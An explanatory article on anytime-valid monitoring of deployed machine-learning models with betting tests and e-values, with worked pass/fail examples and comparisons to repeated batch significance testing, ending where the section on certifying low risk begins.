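# Anytime-valid monitoring of machine learning systems with betting tests, compared with batch evaluation

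## Why can an ordinary significance test not be repeated on live data?

Anytime-valid monitoring is a group of statistical methods for testing a claim about a data source, such as a deployed machine learning model, while the data are still arriving. An evaluator can look at the results after every output and stop at any moment, while keeping the probability of a false alarm below a chosen limit. In batch evaluation, the older alternative, the evaluator collects a preset number of cases and tests them once. Many anytime-valid methods work by betting: the evaluator stakes notional money against the claim that the model behaves acceptably, and counts the winnings as evidence against that claim. These methods are needed because running an ordinary significance test even twice on the same stream can raise the probability of a false alarm above the chosen limit.

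A team might deploy a model to answer customers' questions and tolerate a failure rate of 10%. Each day, its reviewers mark 100 randomly chosen answers as pass or fail. Each mark is a loss, a score between 0 and 1 for one output, where higher is worse. Here a failure scores 1 and a pass scores 0. The model's risk is its expected loss, which in this example is its failure rate. The team cannot observe the risk directly, so it has to judge from the losses whether the risk has gone above 10%.

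A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, the claim being tested, which here is that the risk is at or below 10%. The test produces a p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. If the model fails exactly 10% of the time, a sample of 100 answers contains 15 or more failures with probability 7.3%, and 16 or more with probability 4.0%. A team that rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value is at most 0.05 therefore raises the alarm at 16 failures. The probability of rejecting a true null hypothesis is called the type I error, or false-alarm rate. Here it is 4.0%, just under the 5% limit, which statisticians write as α. Power is the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when it is false. This test has a power of about 87% if the true failure rate is 20%, but only about 43% if it is 15%, so a team that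 cares about small violations needs more than 100 answers.

All of these figures belong to a fixed-sample evaluation: 100 answers, one test. Lindon and Malek (2020), in *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data*, trace the habit to agricultural research, where the outcome of a field trial arrives long after the experiment has begun and there is only one occasion to analyse it. A deployed model offers an occasion every day. The team will look each morning and act on the first bad result, and so its sample size is no longer a number but a stopping time, a moment to stop that depends only on the data seen so far. ("The first day with a p-value below 0.05" is a stopping time. "The day before the failures begin" is not, since it requires knowledge of the future.)

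Telling the team not to look early is poor advice. Lindon and Malek describe a streaming company that compared a new software version with the old one on live traffic. The new version had a bug that affected roughly 60% of devices, and a sequential test caught it in less than a second. A fixed-sample test would have left those users with broken software until the planned sample was complete. Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015) built sequential tests for a commercial platform that compares versions of web pages. In *Always Valid Inference*, they also argue that statistics should accommodate people who watch their experiments, because they do so to find real effects quickly.

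### What repeated looks do to a 5% test

The team can repeat its test on each day's batch of 100 answers alone, or on all the answers collected so far.

When a model sits exactly at the tolerated level, each test on a separate, independent batch has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm. The probability of at least one false alarm in t tests is therefore 1 − (1 − 0.05)^t. With daily tests, this probability passes one half on the fourteenth day and reaches 79% on the thirtieth. GLIDE's *Monitors*, a documentation page for software that tracks the metrics of deployed AI systems, gives this formula as the reason why weekly or daily checks against a fixed threshold are invalid.

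Pooled data need more computation, which Armitage, McPherson and Rowe carried out in 1969. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, tabulated the results for two-sided 5% tests at equally spaced looks at normally distributed data. The table below compares Pocock's figures with the formula for separate batches.

| Number of looks | False-alarm rate, pooled data | False-alarm rate, separate batches |
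|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 10% |
| 5 | 14% | 23% |
| 10 | 19% | 40% |
| 20 | 25% | 64% |
| 50 | 32% | 92% |
| 100 | 37% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 53% | practically 100% |

(Even specialists mix these numbers up. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the commentary on a reporting guideline for randomised trials, attaches the figure of 19% to five looks, when it belongs to ten.)

The columns differ because pooled looks share data. On day ten, nine tenths of the pooled sample is data the team already tested on day nine. The correlation between the test statistics at two looks is the square root of the ratio of the earlier sample size to the later one, or 0.71 between days one and two and 0.95 between days nine and ten. If the ninth look raised no alarm, the tenth probably won't either, so it adds little to the accumulated risk. Ludbrook (2003), in *Interim analyses of data as they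 accumulate in laboratory experimentation*, likewise argues that the formula for independent tests overstates the error on accumulating data, which makes a correction based on it too severe.

With repeated testing, the false-alarm rate rises more slowly at first for pass/fail data than for normal data. Ludbrook reproduces the 1969 figures for a test after every matched pair of subjects. With binary outcomes, the false-alarm rate is 5.5% after 10 pairs, 10.7% after 20 and 22.7% after 100, compared with 19.4%, 24.8% and 37.4% for normal data. The rate starts lower because binary outcomes allow only a few possible p-values in small samples. Even five identical outcomes in a row have a two-sided p-value of 0.0625, so no binary result can trigger an alarm before the sixth pair. A monitor that examines thousands of outputs soon loses this protection.

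These rates hold when the model's true failure rate is exactly 10%, the edge of the null hypothesis. If the true rate is 5%, a batch of 100 answers contains 16 or more failures only about four times in 100,000, and a year of daily tests gives a false alarm with a probability of a little over 1%. Repeated testing therefore causes the most false alarms when a model is only just acceptable. The same is true whenever the null hypothesis is that nothing has changed, because an unchanged model is then always at the edge.

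### Why a false alarm becomes certain

The false-alarm rate in the pooled column rises slowly, but it reaches 100% in Pocock's last entry, for an unlimited number of looks. Suppose that the team looks only after 100 answers, then after 10,000, then after 1,000,000, and so on. At each look after the first, 99% of the data are new, and the test statistic's correlation with its value at the previous look is only 0.1. Each look therefore adds a nearly independent 5% chance of a false alarm, and an endless stream allows infinitely many such looks. The rate rises slowly because each of these looks needs a hundred times as much data as the one before.

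If losses are centred at their true mean and scaled to unit variance, the sum of n losses has a standard deviation of √n, and a two-sided 5% test raises an alarm when the sum goes beyond ±1.96√n. By the law of the iterated logarithm, the sum keeps returning to heights close to √(2n log log n). The ratio of that height to √n is √(2 log log n), which grows without limit, though extremely slowly, so it eventually passes 1.96 or any other constant. A stricter level such as 1% or 0.1% only postpones the alarm. Lindon and Malek conclude that an experimenter who keeps sampling until an ordinary test rejects is guaranteed a rejection.

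Johari and colleagues simulated repeated testing over a finite number of observations, with a safeguard that many practitioners rely on. The experimenter rejects the null hypothesis only if the p-value is below 0.05 and the sample is at least as large as a sample-size calculator requires for the effect observed so far. Even with this safeguard, the false-alarm rate was more than twice the nominal 5% by 10,000 observations. The calculator treats the observed effect as the true effect. When chance produces a low p-value, it also makes the observed effect look large, so the calculator requires a smaller sample.

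The same thing happens with language models. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) studied pipelines in which one language model, the judge, scores another's outputs. To check whether the judge had changed, Li had it re-score a fixed set of human-labelled items at regular intervals. Li then applied what the paper describes as the industry's default check, a 5% test on a rolling window of recent scores, repeated at every new observation. On 60 streams in which nothing changed, the check raised an alarm on 75% for a dataset of assistant answers and 67% for a dataset of summaries. Where the judge did change, 16 of 60 alarms on the assistant data came before the change, which made the check seem faster at detecting changes than it was. On the same assistant data, a betting test with its false-alarm rate limited to 10% raised alarms on 3% of the unchanged streams.

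Purpose-built drift detectors can also raise frequent false alarms. In *When Your Model Stops Working*, Farran (2026) ran seven detectors from a standard software library on 10,000 simulated streams, each of which began with 2,500 observations from a stable source. Four of the seven raised a false alarm on more than 90% of the streams. Farran left every detector at its default settings, so some of these failures probably reflect poorly chosen thresholds as much as repeated testing. One detector, ADWIN, raised false alarms on only 0.9% of the streams, compared with 3.8% for Farran's own anytime-valid monitor. However, ADWIN has no guarantee for the whole stream, because its error bound covers one window at a time and the number of windows keeps growing as the stream runs.

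### Why splitting the error budget is not enough

A team can limit false alarms by using a stricter threshold at each look. If it plans ten looks, it can divide 5% by ten and test at 0.5% each time, and its total false-alarm rate then cannot exceed 5%. When each look includes the data from earlier looks, the threshold can be less strict than this. Pocock calculated that ten equally spaced looks at a level of 1.06% give 5% overall, as do five looks at 1.58%. In a lymphoma trial that Pocock used as an illustration, the p-value at the fifth and last analysis was below 0.05 but not below 0.0158, so the apparent advantage of one drug combination was not significant.

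Clinical trials have used such plans, known as group sequential designs, for decades. They work well when a trial has a planned end, but they require investigators to fix the number of looks in advance, and a deployed model has no set end. If a team plans for a year of daily looks, it will have used its whole error budget on day 365 and will have no valid test for day 366, although the model is still running. Lindon and Malek also point out that these designs place looks at preset sample sizes, while teams want to look at preset times, and traffic varies from day to day.

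A team with no fixed last day can still control its total error by dividing the allowed error into an endless series of unequal shares. The fractions 1/(t(t+1)), that is 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, add up to exactly 1, and Farran uses them to spread a monitor's allowed error over all the days on which a change might begin. If the team applies them to its daily tests instead, day one receives a level of 2.5%, which means an alarm at 17 failures in 100 answers and a power of 81% against a true failure rate of 20%. Day 100 receives about 0.0005%, so the alarm needs 26 failures and the power against the same 20% drops to 9%. The monitor would miss most such violations on day 100, although they do as much harm as on day one. Pooling the data would recover some of the power, but the team would still be treating each look as a separate risk, even though pooled looks mostly repeat one another.

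### A guarantee for every stopping time

What the team needs is a limit on the whole history of the monitor. An ordinary p-value, calculated after n observations, satisfies the condition

P(pₙ ≤ α) ≤ α for each fixed n

when the null hypothesis is true. Johari and colleagues call a sequence of p-values always valid if the same holds at every stopping time T, including one that may never arrive:

P(p_T ≤ α) ≤ α for every stopping time T.

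This property is now commonly called "anytime-valid". It is equivalent to a limit on the probability of ever raising a false alarm, P(pₙ ≤ α for some n) ≤ α. The two are equivalent because the first moment at which the p-value falls to α or below is itself a stopping time, and stopping then gives the highest probability of a false alarm. A guarantee that holds for that stopping time therefore holds for all others.

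*Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) considers a monitor that outputs 0 or 1 after each observation, and requires that the probability of a 1 ever appearing be at most α under every process consistent with the null hypothesis. If α is 5% and a hundred teams each watched an acceptable model forever, on average no more than five would ever see a false alarm. The condition does not require the monitor to detect anything, so one that never outputs a 1 satisfies it. The practical problem is to find, among the monitors that meet the condition, those that react quickly to a real violation. A stricter limit on false alarms also delays true ones.

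Both the objection to repeated testing and the remedy for it are old. Feller objected in 1940 to researchers of extra-sensory perception who sampled until their results became significant, and Anscombe in 1954 called the practice "sampling to a foregone conclusion", as Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022) recount in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*. The modern methods rely on an inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939, which limits the chance that a gambler in a fair game ever multiplies the starting capital by a given factor. Abraham Wald's sequential test appeared in 1945, after being kept secret during the war because it was used in testing munitions. In 1967 Darling and Robbins introduced confidence sequences, series of intervals that all contain the true value at once with a stated probability. The subject remained a niche until about 2017, when, according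 to Ramdas and colleagues, several lines of work produced general methods for complicated null hypotheses at nearly the same time. In 2021 Glenn Shafer argued for treating the bettor's winnings as a measure of evidence in their own right. Monitors for deployed models and for language-model judges, such as Farran's and Li's, date from 2026.

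## How does a bet become a statistical test?

An evaluator can obtain a guarantee that holds at every stopping time by betting on the model's losses at odds that are fair if the model's risk is exactly at the tolerated level. No betting strategy makes money on average against an acceptable model, although any strategy may win by luck for a while, so large winnings are evidence against the model.

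### The rules of the game

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, apply this game to deployed models. If ε is the tolerated risk and α the limit on the false-alarm probability, the game runs as follows:

1. The evaluator starts with a wealth of W₀ = 1.
2. Before output t arrives, the evaluator chooses a betting fraction λₜ between 0 and 1/ε.
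3. The output arrives, and the evaluator observes its loss zₜ.
4. The wealth changes to Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ × (1 + λₜ(zₜ − ε)).
5. If Wₜ is at least 1/α, the evaluator rejects the null hypothesis and raises the alarm. Otherwise the game continues with the next output.

A loss above ε increases the wealth, a loss below ε reduces it, and λ sets the size of the change. The odds are easier to see if the factor in step 4 is rearranged:

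1 + λ(z − ε) = (1 − λε) + λε × (z/ε)

The evaluator keeps a share 1 − λε of the wealth and spends the remaining share, λε, on tickets that cost 1 each and pay z/ε. If the risk is exactly ε, a ticket pays 1 on average, which is a fair price. If the risk is lower, the tickets are overpriced. (The share of the wealth at stake is thus λε. The betting fraction λ itself can be larger than 1.)

The bet λₜ must be predictable, meaning that it may depend on all earlier losses but not on zₜ. Suppose ε is 10% and an evaluator cheats by looking at each result before choosing λ, using 1.111 for failures and 0 for passes. Each failure would double the wealth, and passes would leave it unchanged. The wealth would reach 32 at the fifth failure, which an acceptable model with a 10% failure rate produces after about 50 answers.

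The upper limit of 1/ε on λ prevents the evaluator from betting on credit. At λ = 1/ε the evaluator stakes everything, and a single observed loss of 0 reduces the wealth to zero. With a larger λ the wealth could become negative. Ramdas and colleagues recall the casino practice of raising the stake after each lost bet to recover the money. A gambler with unlimited credit can always come out ahead this way, even in a fair game, so the winnings would not be evidence that the game is unfair. Timans and colleagues also exclude 1/ε itself, so their wealth never reaches zero.

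In a test of whether the risk is too high, λ cannot go below 0. A negative λ would be a bet that losses will be low. That bet makes money when the model is better than required, so the evaluator would end up raising an alarm about a good model.

### Fifteen answers by hand

The team from the earlier example tolerates a failure rate of 10% and accepts a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, so ε = 0.1 and the alarm sounds at a wealth of 1/0.05 = 20. Suppose that the team mainly fears a rise to 20%. The betting fraction aimed at a failure rate q is

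λ = (q − ε) / (ε(1 − ε)),

which is 0.1/0.09 = 1.111 for q = 20%. A failure then multiplies the wealth by 1 + 1.111 × 0.9 = 2, and a pass multiplies it by 1 − 1.111 × 0.1 = 0.889. In terms of tickets, the team stakes one ninth of its wealth on every answer and gets back ten times the stake if the answer fails. The formula also handles partial failures: an answer that reviewers score at 0.5 multiplies the wealth by 1.444.

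The table follows an invented stream of fifteen answers.

| Answer | Result | Wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | pass | 0.89 |
| 2 | fail | 1.78 |
| 3 | pass | 1.58 |
| 4 | pass | 1.40 |
| 5 | fail | 2.81 |
| 6 | pass | 2.50 |
| 7 | fail | 4.99 |
| 8 | fail | 9.99 |
| 9 | pass | 8.88 |
| 10 | pass | 7.89 |
| 11 | pass | 7.02 |
| 12 | fail | 14.03 |
| 13 | pass | 12.47 |
| 14 | pass | 11.09 |
| 15 | fail | 22.17 |

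The alarm sounds at the fifteenth answer, after six failures and nine passes. With a constant λ, the wealth depends only on the number of failures and passes so far, but their order affects when the alarm sounds. If the six failures had come first, the wealth would have reached 32 at the fifth answer.

Taking logarithms turns the rule into a count, and the alarm sounds when the number of failures among n answers reaches 3.7 + 0.145n. With this threshold, the test stays valid however often the team checks the results, unlike an ordinary test. At a true failure rate of 10%, chance fluctuations around the expected 0.1n failures grow slightly faster than √n, so they eventually cross an ordinary test's threshold. The betting threshold is 3.7 + 0.045n above the expected number, and this gap grows faster than the fluctuations. The drawback is a stricter threshold, which after 100 answers is 19 failures,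 compared with 16 for the single test of 100 answers.

### The wealth is a likelihood ratio

The final wealth in the table is 2⁶ × 0.889⁹. The factor 2 is 0.2/0.1, the probability of a failure at the 20% rate divided by its probability at the 10% rate. The factor 0.889 is 0.8/0.9, the same ratio for a pass. The wealth is therefore

(0.2⁶ × 0.8⁹) / (0.1⁶ × 0.9⁹) = 22.17,

and these fifteen results are about 22 times as probable at a failure rate of 20% as at 10%. Statisticians call such a quotient a likelihood ratio, and have used it to compare two hypotheses for about a century.

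*The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* (Shafer, 2019) gives a short proof that every fair bet is a likelihood ratio, so the match does not depend on the numbers chosen in the example. Let P be the distribution under test and S(z) the payoff of a bet that costs 1 and has an expected payoff of 1 under P. The products S(z)P(z) are then non-negative and add up to 1, so they form a probability distribution Q, and S(z) = Q(z)/P(z). Shafer calls Q the alternative implied by the bet. In the example, the implied failure rate is 2 × 0.1 = 20%. Choosing λ therefore means choosing the alternative failure rate. Setting λ = 0 implies a rate of 10%, and setting λ = 10 implies a model that always fails.

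When losses can take any value between 0 and 1, many distributions share the same mean, so there is no single likelihood to put in the denominator of a likelihood ratio. The wealth formula still works because it uses only the mean. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) proves that every process that is fair for all distributions with mean ε has this form, for some predictable choice of λ, so the evaluator gives up no fair bets by using it. A fair bet must pay 1 on average whenever the loss takes two values, one below ε and one above, with a mean of ε. This forces the payoff to be a straight line in the loss z that passes through 1 at z = ε, and 1 + λ(z − ε) is the equation of that line.

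An ordinary significance test is also an all-or-nothing bet. In Shafer's account, the evaluator pays 1 and receives 1/α if the result falls in the rejection region, and nothing otherwise. At α = 0.05, a team that tests 100 answers once and rejects if 16 or more fail receives 20 when it rejects. If the true failure rate is 10%, this happens with probability 4.0%, so the bet pays 0.8 on average, less than the 1 it costs. If only 15 answers fail, the team has nothing left to bet on the next day's answers, whereas the gradual bets in the table leave it money to continue.

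The reciprocal of a p-value also looks like winnings, but it is usually much larger. A single test of the fifteen answers would have given a p-value of about 0.2%, with a reciprocal of about 440, compared with a wealth of 22. *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) explains that the two numbers are not on the same scale because the p-value corresponds to the best all-or-nothing bet chosen after seeing the data, whereas λ has to be fixed beforehand.

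The p-value also depends on the plan for stopping, as Ramdas and Wang illustrate with eight tosses of a coin, seven of them heads. If the experimenter planned eight tosses, the one-sided p-value for a fair coin is 0.035. If the plan was to stop after five heads in a row, which is how this sequence ended, the p-value is 0.078. A bet designed for a coin that lands heads 75% of the time multiplies the bettor's money by 8.5 under either plan.

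### Why the false-alarm limit holds

The null hypothesis states that the expected loss of each output, given everything observed before it, is at most ε. (Whether real data fit this description is a separate matter.) Before output t, the evaluator knows both Wₜ₋₁ and λₜ, so only zₜ is random:

E[Wₜ | past] = Wₜ₋₁ × (1 + λₜ(E[zₜ | past] − ε)) ≤ Wₜ₋₁

The inequality holds because λₜ and Wₜ₋₁ are non-negative and the expected loss is at most ε. A non-negative process that starts at 1 and is not expected to grow is called a test supermartingale. If the expected loss is always exactly ε, the wealth is expected to stay the same, and the process is a test martingale. In either case, the expected wealth after any fixed number of outputs is at most 1.

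Ville's inequality turns this into a limit on false alarms. For any test supermartingale,

P(Wₜ ≥ 1/α for some t) ≤ α.

To prove it, suppose the evaluator stops betting, by setting λ to 0, as soon as the wealth reaches 1/α. This strategy is allowed because the decision to stop uses only losses already seen, so the expected wealth after n outputs is still at most 1. The wealth stays fixed once betting stops, so after n outputs it is at least 1/α exactly when the alarm has sounded by then. Wealth is never negative, so by Markov's inequality the probability of an alarm within n outputs is at most α. If it were higher, the cases with an alarm would alone add more than α × 1/α = 1 to the expected wealth. This bound holds for every n, so it also holds for the endless stream.

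The proof does not depend on how the evaluator chose λ. A poor strategy makes the alarm slow or useless, but it cannot raise the false-alarm rate above α. The proof does, however, require the wealth to be non-negative. If the evaluator could go into debt, large debts on a few streams could offset large winnings on many others, and the average wealth would no longer limit how often large winnings occur.

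The actual false-alarm rate is usually a little below α, because wealth moves in jumps and tends to land above the threshold. Ramdas and colleagues regard this overshoot as a minor effect in practice, but it is noticeable in the running example. There, the alarm always comes with a failure, which doubles the wealth from below 20 to between 20 and 40. If the true failure rate is exactly 10%, the bets are fair, so the expected final wealth is 1. Streams that never raise an alarm end with practically nothing, so this expected wealth comes entirely from streams that stopped with between 20 and 40. The share of streams with a false alarm must therefore be between 1/40 and 1/20, or 2.5% and 5%.

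The guarantee also gives the team an always-valid p-value, as defined by Johari and colleagues. This p-value is 1 divided by the highest wealth reached so far, which is 1/22.17 = 4.5% at the end of the table.

An evaluator can read the wealth as evidence without setting a threshold. Shafer suggests that multiplying the money by 5 might merit attention and that multiplying it by 100 or 1,000 might be conclusive. Low wealth is harder to interpret. If a bettor tests a 10% rate with a bet designed for 20% and loses nearly everything, the data fit 10% better than 20%, but the true rate might still be 12%. When the final wealth is low, Shafer advises trying a rather different bet next time.

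### E-values and e-processes

The wealth after a fixed number of outputs is an e-value, a non-negative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 under the null hypothesis. By Markov's inequality, rejecting the null when an e-value reaches 1/α keeps the type I error at or below α. Ramdas and Wang call the random quantity an e-variable and reserve "e-value" for its observed value, though many writers use "e-value" for both.

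E-values are easy to combine. The average of several e-values is an e-value, even if they all come from the same data. Their product is also an e-value if each one is valid given the results of those before it. Suppose that one team audits a model, reaches a wealth of 5 and runs out of funding. A second team collects new answers only because this result looks promising, and it multiplies its own money by 4. The combined evidence is 20, so the two teams can still reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level. P-values have no such simple rule, because whether the second one exists depends on the first.

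An e-process is a sequence that is an e-value at every stopping time, including those not chosen in advance. Every test supermartingale is an e-process, and Ville's inequality holds for all e-processes. Some e-processes are not test supermartingales, and for some null hypotheses only these make a test possible.

Suppose the team wants to test whether failures occur independently at some constant but unknown rate, against the alternative that they arrive in clusters. A single bet on the next answer has to be acceptable at every possible rate. It can pay at most 1 for a failure, because the rate could be 100%, and at most 1 for a pass, because the rate could be 0%. The bet therefore can't make a profit on either outcome, so every test supermartingale for this null hypothesis is constant or falling.

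To test all constant failure rates together, the team can play a separate game against each one, on the same answers, and report only the lowest wealth. Whatever the true rate is, the reported number cannot exceed the wealth in the game against that rate. That wealth is a test supermartingale, so the reported number is an e-process. Suppose a bettor gives the first answer an even chance of failing and then predicts, with 90% probability, that each answer will have the same result as the one before. If five passes and then five failures arrive, the bettor's predictions gave this sequence a probability of 0.0215. The best-fitting constant rate, 50%, gives it a probability of 0.00098. The lowest wealth is the ratio of the two, 22, and the team can reject every constant rate at once.

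Ramdas and colleagues discuss the closely related problem of testing exchangeability. Data are exchangeable if their order carries no information. There too, no useful supermartingale exists if the bettor uses every observation as it arrives, but a useful e-process does. They also describe how hiding part of the data from the bettor can make a useful supermartingale possible.

Papers use the term "e-process" differently. *Bayes, E-values, and Testing* (Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi, 2026) defines an e-process as a supermartingale, while Timans and colleagues use "e-process" and "wealth process" interchangeably. The difference doesn't matter for a test of whether the risk exceeds ε, because the wealth in step 4 meets both the narrow and the wide definitions.

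### From one test to a confidence sequence

A team may want to know how high the failure rate is, as well as whether it exceeds 10%. It can find out by playing one game for every candidate value m between 0 and 1, each with its own starting wealth of 1:

Wₜ(m) = (1 + λ₁(m)(z₁ − m)) × … × (1 + λₜ(m)(zₜ − m))

Here the null hypothesis is that the risk equals m exactly, so the evaluator may bet in either direction, with λ anywhere between −1/(1 − m) and 1/m. At each moment, the evaluator keeps only the candidate values of m whose games have wealth below 1/α. The sets of remaining candidates form a confidence sequence, meaning that with probability at least 1 − α, every set in the sequence contains the true risk.

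Waudby-Smith and Ramdas's proof takes one step. The true risk μ is one of the candidates, and the evaluator discards it only if the wealth in the game against μ reaches 1/α. By Ville's inequality, the probability that this ever happens is at most α. The evaluator plays infinitely many games but needs no correction for multiple testing, because only one candidate is true and only its game can produce an error.

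A simple strategy for pass/fail data is to estimate the probability that the next answer is a failure as (failures so far + 1)/(answers so far + 2), and to use that estimate to bet in every game. After the fifteen answers in the table, the resulting 95% confidence sequence gives an interval of 11% to 75%, which is very wide but already excludes 10%. If the stream reaches 20 failures in 100 answers, the interval is 9% to 35%, and with 200 failures in 1,000 answers it is 16% to 25%. An exact 95% confidence interval for 20 failures in 100 answers is narrower, at 13% to 29%, but it is valid only if the team chose the sample size in advance.

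The lower end of the interval fell from 11% to 9% between the fifteenth answer and the hundredth, but the team can still exclude 10%. The guarantee covers all the intervals together, so a value that has dropped out once can stay out. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas recommend reporting only the values that belong to every interval so far. After 100 answers, that leaves a range no wider than 11% to 35%.

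## What does the false-alarm guarantee promise, and what breaks it?

A betting monitor comes with a single guarantee. If the null hypothesis holds throughout, the probability of ever raising an alarm is at most α:

if E[zₜ | past] ≤ ε for every t, then P(Wₜ ≥ 1/α for some t) ≤ α.

The limit covers every stopping rule, including deciding to extend monitoring because the wealth looks promising. It also holds exactly in small samples, because Ville's inequality uses no large-sample approximation. The evaluator controls the bets, and must fix each λ before the loss arrives and never stake more than the current wealth. The condition on the losses is easy to misread, and depends on the model and on how its outputs reach the monitor.

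### Losses may depend on one another

Timans and colleagues assume only the bound on each loss's conditional mean. The losses need not be independent or come from one fixed distribution. For example, the false-alarm limit holds for a model that fails on 10% of answers after a pass and 2% after a failure, and for a model whose failure rate varies between 3% and 9% with the day's topics.

The guarantee may not apply even when the overall failure rate is at the tolerated 10%. Suppose that failures cluster, so that an answer fails with probability 50% after a failure and 5.6% after a pass. In the long run, 10% of answers fail, but the risk after each failure is five times the tolerated level, so the null hypothesis is false and the guarantee does not apply. With α at 5%, the bet from the earlier example, aimed at a failure rate of 20%, raises an alarm on such a stream with a probability between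 21% and 27%.

Clusters like this arise when reviewers mark every answer in a conversation separately, since one misunderstanding can spoil several answers in a row. The team can avoid this by treating each conversation as one observation and averaging the losses within it. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses such blocks to compare language models on fixed benchmarks. In its simulations, methods that bet item by item exceeded their error limit when the turns of a dialogue depended on one another. Gao, Zhang and colleagues also warn that nobody can tell from a finished table of scores whether the observations were independent. Runs with different random seeds may still be dependent if they share a cache, a provider's internal state or a source of randomness in the judge.

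### Tolerable at every step, or tolerable on average

A team that tolerates a failure rate of 10% might mean that the risk never exceeds 10%, or that it has not exceeded 10% on average so far. If μₜ stands for E[zₜ | past], these are two null hypotheses:

- per step: μₜ ≤ ε for every t
- running average: (μ₁ + … + μₜ)/t ≤ ε for every t

Suppose a model gives 100 answers a day and fails on 5% of them from Monday to Saturday and 20% on Sundays. If monitoring starts on a Monday, the average risk so far never exceeds 7.2%, so the running-average null is true, but the per-step null is false every Sunday. A bettor who sets λ to 1.111 on Sundays and 0 on other days gains 4.4 in log-wealth on an average Sunday, which is more than the ln 20 = 3.0 needed for an alarm at a wealth of 20.

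Choe and Ramdas (2021), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, call the per-step null "strong" and the running-average null "weak". Their example is a forecaster who does slightly better than a rival every seventh day and much worse on the other days. A powerful test will reject the strong null that this forecaster is never better, and a reader could easily mistake the rejection for evidence that the forecaster is better overall.

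The Sunday bettor's alarm is correct for the per-step null but false for the running-average null, so a test of the running average has to restrict the bets. Keeping λ constant is enough, because under the running-average null the expected losses on steps where μᵢ is below ε then offset the expected gains on steps where it is above. The expected factor at step i is 1 + λ(μᵢ − ε), and because 1 + x never exceeds eˣ, the product of these factors is at most exp(λ Σ(μᵢ − ε)). Under the running-average null that sum is never positive, so the product is at most 1. The wealth divided by this product is a test martingale, and the wealth never exceeds it, so the wealth is an e-process.

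Leaderboards need a similar restriction. The claim that one model is no better than another on a benchmark limits only the average over all items, so the first model may still be much better on some of them. Gao, Zhang and colleagues found two models with opposite strengths on different items of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, whose average scores differed by only 0.008. They prove that, within their construction, the stake on each block must be proportional to that block's weight in the benchmark. Otherwise, the wealth could drift upwards even though the claim is true.

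Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, monitor the running average. They note that the betting intervals of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas require all losses to have the same mean. They therefore use another type of confidence sequence, which allows the mean to change.

The choice between the two nulls depends on what the team wants to prevent. A per-step test protects the people who use the model on Sundays, but a rejection shows only that the risk exceeded ε at some point. A running average can stay at or below ε through a short lapse, and also through a long one that follows a good start. If a model fails at 5% for 100 days and at 20% after that, the running average stays at or below 10% for another 50 days.

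### Where betting loses nothing

For some null hypotheses, such as a constant but unknown failure rate, no step-by-step bet can make a profit, so the evaluator needs a more general e-process. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (October 2026) proves that this problem never arises for a large class of nulls.

The theorem concerns robust models of an environment, which give a set of plausible probability distributions for the next observation after every possible history. Each set is a polytope, meaning all mixtures of finitely many distributions. An environment is consistent with the model if its actual next-step distribution always lies in the current set, even if that distribution changes at every step. For every monitor that keeps its false-alarm probability at or below α, there is a betting monitor with the same limit that raises its first alarm at least as early on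 every history the model allows. The per-step null for pass/fail losses is a simple case, in which the set always consists of the failure probabilities from 0 to ε.

In the paper's running example, an agent moves along a line of cells. The model predicts that a step to the right succeeds with a probability between 65% and 85%. A bet that pays 1.1 if the step succeeds and 0.4 if the agent slips is fair, because even at 85% it returns only 0.995 on average. In reality, a wind blowing to the right raises the probability to 95%. Wealth then grows by about 4.5% per step, and an agent that always moves right triggers the alarm after about 67 steps.

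The proof relies on fork-convexity, which *Testing exchangeability* (Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues, 2021) uses to show what test supermartingales cannot detect. A null hypothesis is fork-convex if splicing two permitted distributions, so that the data follow one up to some moment and the other afterwards, always gives another permitted distribution. The per-step null is fork-convex because it places a separate limit on every step. The null of a constant unknown rate is not, because a stream that fails at 30% for a while and then at 70% has no constant rate. But a test supermartingale that is valid for every constant rate is also valid for every spliced stream, so it cannot be used to distinguish the two. Splicing can approximate any distribution over sequences of passes and failures.

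The running-average null is not fork-convex either. With ε at 10%, it allows a tenth answer that is almost certain to fail if the first nine carried almost no risk. If a bet had to be fair at each step, its wealth therefore could not grow on a failure from the tenth answer on. The constant stake avoids this restriction because its wealth is an e-process but not a supermartingale.

The theorem shows that a suitable betting monitor exists, but not which bets an evaluator should place.

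### What an alarm and a silence mean

The guarantee sets no minimum power, so a valid monitor can be very slow. The October 2026 paper reports mean detection times for an agent that usually moves left on a line of 13 cells. A monitor given the true wind took about 130 steps to detect it. Monitors that had to learn their bets took about 350 steps if they used the agent's position, and about 2,100 if they learned each transition separately. A third design, which used only the probabilities the model had assigned to the outcomes, took about 1,200. When the agent moved left and right equally often, that design could not detect the wind because its errors in the two directions cancelled out. Every monitor tested still had a false-alarm rate below 5% across 148 settings in which the environment matched the model.

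A poorly aimed bet can also miss a violation that lasts forever. The bet in the running example targets a failure rate of 20%, and its wealth tends to shrink whenever the true rate is below 14.5%. If the model fails on 12% of answers, which is more than the team tolerates, this monitor has only a 14% to 20% chance of ever raising an alarm. Polson and colleagues point out that validity alone implies no rate of growth in wealth. Their example is a bettor who stops betting at a fixed time and whose wealth then stays constant.

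The probability that an alarm is false can be much higher than α. Suppose a company monitors 1,000 models, of which 10 violate their limits, and every monitor detects every violation. With α at 5%, the 990 acceptable models can produce about 50 false alarms, so one alarm in six would be genuine. To calculate the probability that a particular model is safe, the company would need to know how common violations are, which the test does not use.

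### Certifying a low risk

To show that the risk is low, the team has to bet against the claim that it is high:

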